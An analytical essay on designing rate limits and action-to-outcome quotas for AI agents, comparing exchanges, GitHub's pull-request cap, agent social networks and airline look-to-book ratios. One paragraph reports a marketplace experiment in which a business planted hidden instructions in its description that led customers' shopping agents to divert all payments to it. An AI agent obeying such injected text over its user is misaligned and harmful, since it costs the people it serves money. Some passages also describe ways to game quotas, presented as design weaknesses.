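Mathub, a collaboration site with a forum and a wiki, lets each bot send 60 requests a minute, of which at most 10 may write to the forum and 5 to the wiki (*Rate Limiting*). Stricter limits on writing make sense because people have to deal with whatever a bot writes, while reading uses only the site's computers. But a bot could still write to the forum 14,400 times a day, so this limit protects the computers better than it protects the readers.

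Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, limits both posts and comments. According to a copy of its instructions hosted by Implexa, an established agent may post once every 30 minutes and a new one once every two hours. Agents may comment once every 20 seconds, up to 50 times a day, so an agent commenting at the maximum rate would reach its daily limit in just over 16 minutes. The 20-second limit controls bursts, as throttles do on exchanges, and the daily limit controls the total, as exchange fees do.

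Another copy, Smithery's *Moltbook*, gives a limit of 50 comments an hour, or up to 1,200 a day. At least one of the two copies is presumably out of date. According to a copy hosted by LM Studio, Moltbook may also make an agent solve a challenge before its comment becomes visible, although trusted agents are exempt. The challenge works a little like a message fee, but it takes computing time instead of money.

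Bluesky, a social network that also admits bots, counts most requests by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In October 2025, it allowed 3,000 requests from one address every five minutes. It limited some actions by account instead, allowing each account to change its username up to 10 times in five minutes and 50 times a day. Bluesky set one of its thresholds with the most active human users in mind, which is a reasonable starting point for agent limits, although an agent can keep up the busiest person's pace day and night.

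Developers can also limit the agents they build. An agent acts by making tool calls, which use outside software to, for example, search the web or run a program. If a web page keeps failing to load, the agent may try it repeatedly. A cap of 50 tool calls per task would end this loop. European trading firms must similarly limit how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. The cap mainly protects whoever pays for the agent. It protects the websites the agent visits less, because 10,000 tasks could still produce 500,000 calls.

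### GitHub's cap on open requests

On the code-hosting service GitHub, an outside contributor proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews the request and either merges it into the code or closes it. AI agents can write pull requests in minutes, but people still take about as long as before to review them.

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests a user may have open in a project at once (GitHub, 2026). The cap applies only to users without write access, the permission to change the code directly. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told colleagues on the open-source project GRASS that they could set the cap anywhere from 1 to 1,000. An agent's requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the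 noise*, so a user who runs ten agents from one account gets no extra allowance.

This differs from a throttle because it limits how many requests are waiting, not how fast they arrive. If the cap is *K* and each request stays open for *W* days on average, a contributor who waits for every review can open

*K* / *W*

requests a day. With a cap of 3 and an average wait of six days, that is one every two days. If maintainers fall behind and the wait doubles, it becomes one every four days. The limit therefore tightens automatically when reviewers are busiest.

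But contributors can also close their own requests. An agent could open and close hundreds a day without having more than three open at once, much as a quote stuffer enters and cancels orders. Draft requests do not count towards the cap. The biggest gap is that the cap applies to each project separately, so a user with three open requests in each of 400 projects has 1,200 in total. GitHub acknowledges this problem and is exploring limits across projects. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes a central setting, released in August, for all of an organisation's projects. This saves maintainers work but seems to apply the same cap to each project, not a shared total.

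There is little evidence that the cap works. GitHub quotes maintainers who like it, including one from AutoGPT who says it has made his team want to review requests again, but does not report how many requests projects received before and after they set a cap. GitHub reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month recently. But those figures count only merged requests, many of which probably came from people with write access, whom the cap does not affect.

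Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors. Choinière chose not to exempt even close collaborators unless they complained, so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked one of their accounts. For the same reason, a higher limit would be safer than a full exemption. European regulators had a similar concern about a trading firm that was exempt from ratio fees.

### Proposals for networks of agents

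A limit on each agent may not prevent problems that arise between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. If a book started at $50 and each round of price changes added 25%, the price would pass $24 million after 59 rounds. With a limit of one round an hour, this would take about two and a half days. The limit would give the owners time to notice, but it would not stop the programs from raising the price.

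In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such problems could grow if a handful of AI models make decisions for a vast number of agents, because similar agents may all act at once. If 100,000 shopping agents each send one request in the same second, none breaks a limit of one request a minute per agent, but a service that can process 20,000 requests a second would need five seconds to clear them.

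For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to pause, or to return to their earlier strategies, when the system's behaviour crosses a threshold. Regulators might also control when models update, or limit how many agents interact at once, for example through a charge like the congestion charges that cities impose on drivers. Such a charge would respond to the total load, whereas a quota for each agent would not. Hammond and colleagues offer these as directions for further work and do not propose thresholds or prices.

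Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect personal assistants to bargain with each other faster and faster, which they call high-frequency negotiation. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. A user with 50 agents would have no more to spend than a user with one. Unlike a fixed quota, this would let users prioritise the actions that matter most to them. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents might bid more skilfully, so equal budgets would not guarantee equal results.

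The scheme also fails if one person can collect many budgets under false names. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems scan a person's iris, and others rely on verified members to vouch for newcomers.

One proposal for enforcing the rules combines automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer that can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts for the hardest cases. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 supports freezing transactions, because warnings alone did not stop the trader. But a mistaken freeze could do harm, for example by stopping an honest agent from buying a ticket before the price rises.

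Quotas need a reliable way to tell agents apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each agent instance, which is a running copy of an agent with its own user, history and tools. A separate system could link the instance to a person or company without making that identity public. A service could choose whether to count actions by instance or by user, just as an exchange can count messages by session or by member.

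Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents' traffic on existing services, which would let a service set different limits for agents and people. However, an agent facing a stricter limit in its own channel has a reason to pose as a person, so the service would have to offer agents something in return, such as data that is easier to read. Identifiers have a similar weakness, because they help only if other services recognise them.

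### An experiment with shopping agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents bought meals and building work from other agents. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They ran each experiment five times.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase was

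*V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If that average was $20, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 from a suitable meal and lost $18 on an unsuitable one.

In the experiment's larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% when GPT-4o ran their agents, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. A modest limit on how many businesses an agent may contact might therefore reduce customers' gains only slightly. This conclusion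 is tentative because the experiment varied the number of search results, not the number of messages an agent could send.

Agents chose the first business to reply in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose contractors (60% against 13.3%). If the three businesses were identical, as they were in a companion test of search order, the agents lost nothing by taking the first offer. The result is therefore better evidence that agents did not wait than that they would have missed a better offer.

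A throttle would not remove the advantage of replying first, since replying takes only one message. A market could instead collect proposals for 30 seconds and deliver them together. The companion test suggests this could help, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly between identical businesses, regardless of the businesses' order in the search results. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

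### How far the comparison with exchanges holds

Four features of exchanges make message limits easier to enforce. The table shows how exchanges compare on these features with a shopping market, a code repository such as GitHub, and an open network, where accounts are easy to create and no single company runs the whole system.

| Feature of an exchange | Shopping market | Code repository | Open network |
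|---|---|---|---|
| Identified members | Yes, if the market requires it | Accounts, often under pseudonyms | Weak |
| Standard messages | For offers and payments, but not conversation | For the form of a request, but not its content | Only for technical requests |
| One operator sees all traffic | Within one market | Within one hosting service | No |
| Result known at once | Payment, but not satisfaction | No | Usually no clear result |

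Exchanges have these features only in part. Firms in electricity trading have used other companies' identities, and an exchange does not see orders for the same share on rival exchanges. The differences between exchanges and AI agent systems are still large enough to matter.

**Identity.** A firm needs an exchange's approval to become a member, and it cannot easily replace a membership it has lost. An agent's account may be cheap to replace. If a new account costs *c* and allows *Q* actions before the operator closes it, each extra action costs

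*c* / *Q*

Suppose an account on an agents' social network costs 50 cents to set up and lasts ten days. An agent that posts every half hour makes 480 posts, at about 0.1 cents each. If the network treats the account as new for all ten days and allows only one post every two hours, the cost rises to about 0.4 cents per post. A spammer will keep creating accounts as long as a post is worth more than that.

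Moltbook makes it harder to register extra agents by requiring a human to claim each one. The person has to verify an email address and post a message on Twitter (now X), according to a copy of its instructions on skills.cat. This is still much weaker than an exchange's membership check. A shopping market can do better because it handles payments and can link an agent to a payment card or a company. GitHub's cap is tied to accounts, so a user could presumably get a second allowance by opening a second account.

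Counting by IP address, as Bluesky does for most requests, avoids the need to identify anyone. But a firm with 20 addresses can send 60,000 requests in five minutes, while hundreds of people in an office may have to share the allowance for a single address.

Orders on an exchange are standardized, and each takes a similar amount of work to process. An agent's message may be a short question or a long document, and a single message can do a lot of damage. In another of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a limit on the number of messages would not have stopped a business that hid false instructions in its description, telling customers' agents to choose it or to avoid its competitors. The instructions often diverted all payments to that business when the customers' agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open models.

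In a code repository, a pull request may correct one spelling mistake or change 5,000 lines. A cap on the number of requests gives contributors a reason to combine unrelated changes into one request, which is then harder to review. Ratio limits on exchanges have the opposite effect, encouraging firms to split their trades.

In the simulated market, every agent registers with one central server that handles all searches, messages, proposals and payments. The server could count them as easily as an exchange's gateway counts orders. A real shopping agent may visit 50 shops, and each shop can count only the requests it receives. That is a minor problem for protecting each shop's computers, but a serious one if the agents together could disrupt prices or supplies.

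On Bluesky's network, each account has a host that stores its data and limits its requests. Anyone can set up a host, so a strict limit on one may only encourage agents to use another. The rest of the network can limit what it accepts from each host, but that could also penalise the host's other users.

Even an operator that sees all activity may miss a problem if it looks only at individual agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is an average of about 58 each, so the count for each agent can look modest while the total is large. The investor Tunguz found a similar pattern on Moltbook, where activity grew from 42 posts on 28 January 2026 to 36,905 three days later. The 98,353 posts he collected came from 24,144 authors, or about four each. If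 each of those authors had posted every half hour, they would have produced almost 1.2 million posts a day without breaking the limit for established agents. To control the total, a service also needs a limit on all agents together or an alarm for sharp rises in their combined traffic.

An order-to-trade ratio works on an exchange because the exchange can tell immediately whether an order has traded. A similar quota for AI agents would need a definition of success and a rule for actions whose results are still unknown. A customer who has paid for goods in a shopping market may return them a week later. A pull request can wait for weeks, and a maintainer may reject good work because the project does not need it. For a post on a social network, it is unclear what would count as success. A limit on the number of calls or posts does not require this information.

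## Ratios of actions to outcomes as a quota for AI agents

An operator can tie an AI agent's limit to its results by capping its action-to-outcome ratio. This ratio is the number of actions the agent takes divided by the number of completed results, such as purchases or accepted contributions. Unlike a plain limit on actions, the cap distinguishes an agent that buys something after ten searches from one that searches all day and buys nothing. It works like a cap on order-to-trade ratios, and cryptocurrency exchanges and flight sellers already have limits of this kind. Its main weakness is that it does not limit the total number of actions.

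### Two formulas

Suppose an agent takes *A* actions and achieves *O* outcomes in a period, and the operator permits *r* actions per outcome. A pure cap requires

*A* ≤ *rO*

The operator can also give every agent a starting allowance of *b* actions, so that the rule becomes

*A* ≤ *b* + *rO*

Suppose a shopping site counts each offer an agent views as one action and permits 50 actions per purchase. The table shows the maximum number of offers that three invented agents could view, with no allowance and with an allowance of 500.

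| Agent | Offers viewed | Purchases | Maximum under pure cap | Maximum with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 40 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Careful searcher | 300 | 1 | 50 | 550 |
| Bulk buyer | 4,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,500 |

The pure cap penalises new agents and agents that search carefully. If the site checked it before every action, no agent could start, because an agent has to view an offer before buying. The European order-to-trade ratio has a similar problem with members who make no trades.

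The allowance solves the newcomer's problem but only delays the careful searcher's. After one purchase, the searcher has 250 views left, so it would run out before it finished comparing another 300 offers. An agent that views more than 50 offers per purchase will eventually use up its allowance.

The bulk buyer could view another 6,000 offers without buying anything and still be within both limits, even though it already creates 13 times as much work for the site as the careful searcher. That may be acceptable if its purchases pay for the computers, but not if the computers are overloaded.

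The site could be more lenient with careful searchers by counting all of a shopping service's customers together. If one customer's agent views 300 offers and ten others view 10 each, and all of them buy once, the service has about 36 views per purchase. However, this favours large services, because a new one with only two customers, both careful searchers, would exceed the pure cap.

### Allowances on cryptocurrency exchanges

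Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, uses a rule very close to the formula with an allowance. According to its *Rate limits and user limits*, each account starts with 10,000 requests and earns one more for every USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) it trades. If a trader's orders are for 100 USDC each, one in a hundred has to trade.

An account that has used up its quota can still send one request every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. Cancellations have a higher limit, so the account can still withdraw orders after reaching the limit for other requests.

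Hyperliquid counts all trading since an account was created. An account that trades 50 million USDC in its first year and sends 10 million requests could save about 40 million requests for later, though separate rate limits restrict how quickly it can use them. When the system is congested, Hyperliquid also caps each account's share of the available capacity at twice its share of the previous day's trading through waiting orders. An account with 1% of that trading can use at most 2% of the capacity. Read literally, this rule gives newcomers no capacity during congestion, but it does respond to the total load.

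Traders can also buy requests for 0.0005 USDC each, according to Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint*. At that price, the starting allowance is worth only 5 USDC, so traders have little reason to open extra accounts to get it. They could also earn a request by trading 1 USDC with themselves, but buying one is cheaper unless the fake trade costs less than 0.05% of its value.

*Spot Unfilled Order Count Rules* describes how Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, limits unfilled orders in its spot market, where people trade the coins themselves. Each new order adds 1 to an account's count, and the first time any part of an order trades, the count falls by 1 or more. An order that waits in the book before trading can lower the count further, by 5 in Binance's example. Cancelling an order does not change the count. In November 2023, Binance (2023) set the limits at 100 unfilled orders per ten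 seconds and 200,000 per day.

Unlike Hyperliquid, Binance does not let traders save up credit. Its count of unfilled orders cannot fall below zero, so an account that made a thousand successful trades in the morning has no more room for unfilled orders in the afternoon than a new account. This limit is a sensible protection against an agent that behaves well for months and then malfunctions.

For futures, Binance (2020) compares the quantity an account ordered in the past ten minutes with the quantity that traded. The rules apply to an account that places at least 10,000 orders in one contract during that time. If 1% or less of the quantity traded, the account cannot open or increase a position in that contract for five minutes. Ten violations within a day lead to a two-hour restriction. Binance last updated these rules in September 2025.

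An account with 9,999 orders and no trades passes, but one more order subjects all 10,000 to the test. For ordinary users, this threshold falls as they spread their orders over more contracts, to about 1,900 orders for someone active in ten. Binance also reserves the right to act against people who open several accounts to avoid the rules.

Binance also rewards high ratios of trades to orders by giving high-volume futures traders additional capacity if more than 1% of their orders fill (Binance, 2022). A new trader does not get this additional capacity but keeps the ordinary limit.

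### Searches per flight booking

Airlines have a similar measure, the look-to-book ratio, which is the number of searches per booking. Each search costs money because the airline's systems may have to check seats, fares and conditions before making an offer. Most airlines limit this ratio, according to *Is there any limit to how many searches I can make* by Duffel, which sells other companies access to airlines' booking systems. Customers who rely on Duffel's agreements with airlines may make 1,500 searches per booking.

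Limits vary widely. One undated contract clause in Law Insider's *Look to Book Ratio* lets the airline software company Navitaire charge a customer who makes more than 80 searches per booking.

Duffel charges half a US cent for each excess search. Duffel's *What is Excess Search* gives the example of a customer who makes 10 bookings in a month and gets 15,000 free searches. If the customer runs 25,000 searches, it owes $50 for the extra 10,000. Exchanges charge the same kind of fee for messages above an allowance per trade. Duffel's fee is easier on newcomers than a pure cap, because a company with no bookings could still test its software, paying $50 for 10,000 searches.

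Duffel warns that its limit may not suit metasearch sites, which compare offers from many sellers, or calendars that show fares for many dates. A metasearch site often sends travellers elsewhere to book, so it makes searches while another company gets the bookings. A personal AI agent could have the same problem if it compares fares on five sites and buys on one, because the other four would record only searches.

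According to PhocusWire, the aviation data company OAG estimates that airlines once processed 100 to 200 searches per ticket and now process 10,000 to 20,000. OAG expects about 200,000 as AI agents take over travel planning. These figures are rough, but OAG's *AI in Aviation* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the projected increase: until now, a person has had to sit at a screen and click.

Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes an extreme case in which Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, wanted one ticket. He used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to collect 881,076 fare options from the Etihad Airways website. Duffel's fee would have been about $4,400 if each option had needed its own search, but one search can return many options, so the real number of searches was probably much lower.

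A price per search has an advantage over a fixed ratio because some purchases justify more searching than others. Suppose fares are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and an agent decides in advance to check *n* of them. The lowest fare it finds will average

100 + 100 / (*n* + 1)

dollars. The last search therefore saves an average of 100 / [*n*(*n* + 1)] dollars. At half a cent per search, it is worth checking 140 fares. If the fares instead ranged over $1,000, it would be worth checking 446. A cap of 140 would suit the cheaper trip but cut the other search short, whereas the same fee would work for both.

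Travel companies are also reconsidering what to count. *Look-to-Book* (2025), from the airline trade association IATA, introduces a white paper written with airlines, technology companies and sellers. The white paper's proposed measures include the computing power used per order. This would count a complicated search as more than a simple one, which is useful for agents whose requests vary in size. But an agent would need to know before sending a request how much computing power it would use.

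Another response is to ignore some searches. In Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches*, an executive at the airline technology company Accelya says its system can refuse to answer worthless requests, such as a bot asking for fares on a long series of dates. However, a traveller with flexible dates might ask an agent to make the same request.

### Pages crawled per visitor

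Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio for AI companies. This is the number of pages a company's bots fetch, or crawl, for each visit that its services send back. The ratio is a measurement, not a quota.

Anthropic's crawl-to-click ratio fell from 286,000 in January 2025 to 38,000 in July, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) reports that it was below 2,000 by June 2026. Google's search crawler had a ratio between about 3 and 30 in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

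These differences partly reflect what the bots are for. PPC Land reports that training AI models accounted for roughly 80% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025. A bot that collects training data does not show anyone a link, so it cannot generate visits, and a pure cap would amount to a ban. Some publishers may want a ban, but they could block training crawlers without calculating a ratio.

The ratio can also change because of how websites count visits. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT's links stopped identifying where visitors came from, so websites could no longer credit ChatGPT for people who still followed them. SEOmator sells services to website owners, so its account needs confirmation. If it is right, a quota based on this ratio could penalise OpenAI for a change in its links rather than for more crawling.

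Even figures from the same company can differ. PPC Land points out that one Cloudflare series put Google's ratio at about 14 or 15 in mid-2025, while another put it at 5.4. Google would have exceeded a limit of 10 according to the first series but not the second.

### The same ratio with twice the work

Suppose a fraction *p* of an agent's actions succeed, so that *O* = *pA*. The pure cap then becomes

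*A* ≤ *rpA*, or 1 ≤ *rp*

A cap on the ratio of actions to outcomes does not limit the total number of actions. If the operator permits 50 actions per outcome, an agent that succeeds at least 2% of the time can take any number of actions, with or without a starting allowance.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could matter for reviewers. It studies a software company that set out to double merged pull requests per engineer with AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

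The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which raised the number of pull requests per merge from about 1.10 to 1.18. A cap of 1.5 pull requests per merge would have allowed both ratios.

He and colleagues studied people using AI tools and did not test a quota, but their results show that the workload can double while the ratio hardly changes.

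Overload may also make a ratio quota easier to satisfy if busy reviewers approve requests with less scrutiny, since each approval lets the agent send more. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment in review fell from about 39% to 21%. GitHub's cap on open requests instead becomes stricter under overload, because slower reviews leave less room for new requests.

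The company's developers did not undo merged changes more often, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed. Fast approval is common elsewhere too. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no outside reviews or comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not AI had helped write the code.

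An operator that wants to protect reviewers also needs to limit the total number of pull requests. If 20 reviewers can each properly examine five a day, the project can accept 100 a day from everyone combined. A ratio could help decide how to divide those 100 among submitters, but it cannot increase the number reviewers can handle.

### Who decides what counts

A shop will naturally count purchases as outcomes. Suppose an agent compares 300 laptops and correctly advises its user to keep the old one. The user has benefited, but the shop records no outcome. Once the agent has used its allowance, it can continue searching only if it buys something, so the quota rewards purchases that the user may not need. A market maker faces less of this conflict because it wants its orders to trade.

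Maintainers of a code repository decide which contributions to accept based partly on who submits them. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most for whether a request was merged, for both human and AI contributions. If maintainers are slower to accept good work from strangers, newcomers earn fewer outcomes for it. A ratio would then also allow them fewer submissions, making it harder for them to become known.

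Reports of software bugs raise the same difficulty. A project could allow everyone three reports, plus two for each earlier report that it confirmed, so someone with one confirmed report could file five in total. This would restrict an agent that sends hundreds of invented bugs, but the project would have to decide how to treat a real bug that someone else had already reported. If duplicates do not count, a careful researcher can lose access because others reported the same bugs first.

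If the project pays for valid reports, it also has a financial reason to reject them, and each rejection would reduce the reporter's future allowance. A right of appeal would help. A separate route for urgent reports would also help, because a serious security flaw should not have to wait until its finder earns another submission.

### Outcomes that arrive late

If an agent takes *a* actions a day and the first results arrive after *D* days, it needs a starting allowance of at least

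*a* × *D*

An agent that opens four pull requests a day and waits ten days for decisions needs an allowance of 40. If the wait doubles, it needs 80, or it must slow to two a day. Until the first decisions arrive, the allowance works much like GitHub's cap on open requests. After that, each accepted request makes room for *r* more, so a successful agent can soon exceed its original rate.

In Binance's spot market, an order placed yesterday still reduces today's unfilled count when it trades, but in its futures market, a trade from an earlier ten-minute period does not improve the current ratio. Ignoring late outcomes keeps the calculation simple and may be reasonable when most orders trade quickly. It would suit pull requests poorly, because an agent could be blocked while good work waited for review.

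Some outcomes can also be reversed. If a customer returns a purchase after a week, the shop could withdraw the 50 views the agent earned from it. But the agent may already have used them, and the customer may have returned the item because it arrived broken. Granting the views only after the return period ends avoids this problem, but agents then need a larger starting allowance.

### Cheap outcomes

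If the cheapest outcome that counts costs *c*, an agent can buy additional actions for

*c* / *r*

each. With 50 views per purchase, a sticker that costs 10 cents provides views at 0.2 cents apiece, less than half of Duffel's charge for an excess search. If the shop gives full refunds and does not withdraw the views, they are almost free. Someone who runs both a shop and a customer's agent could also have them trade with each other.

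The prediction that agents or their owners would do this is an inference from exchanges, where electricity traders have reported placing tiny orders to lower their ratios. The experiment with shopping agents in the previous section did not impose a ratio, so it does not test this prediction. The study by He and colleagues is somewhat more relevant because the company openly used merged pull requests as its target. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. However, a quota would give people a stronger reason to split their work, because they could lose access rather than just miss a target.

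An operator can make cheap outcomes less useful by counting outcomes by value, as Hyperliquid does, instead of by number. If a shop allows one view per euro spent, the 10-cent sticker earns only a tenth of a view. But someone who compares 300 offers before buying a 20-euro book earns only 20 views, while a company that orders 10,000 euros of office furniture earns 10,000. Applying both a ratio by number and a ratio by value, as the EU does with orders, would stop more tricks but would be even harder on the person buying the book. A small fee for views beyond the starting allowance would be fairer to that customer, who would pay 1 euro for 200 extra views at half a cent each.
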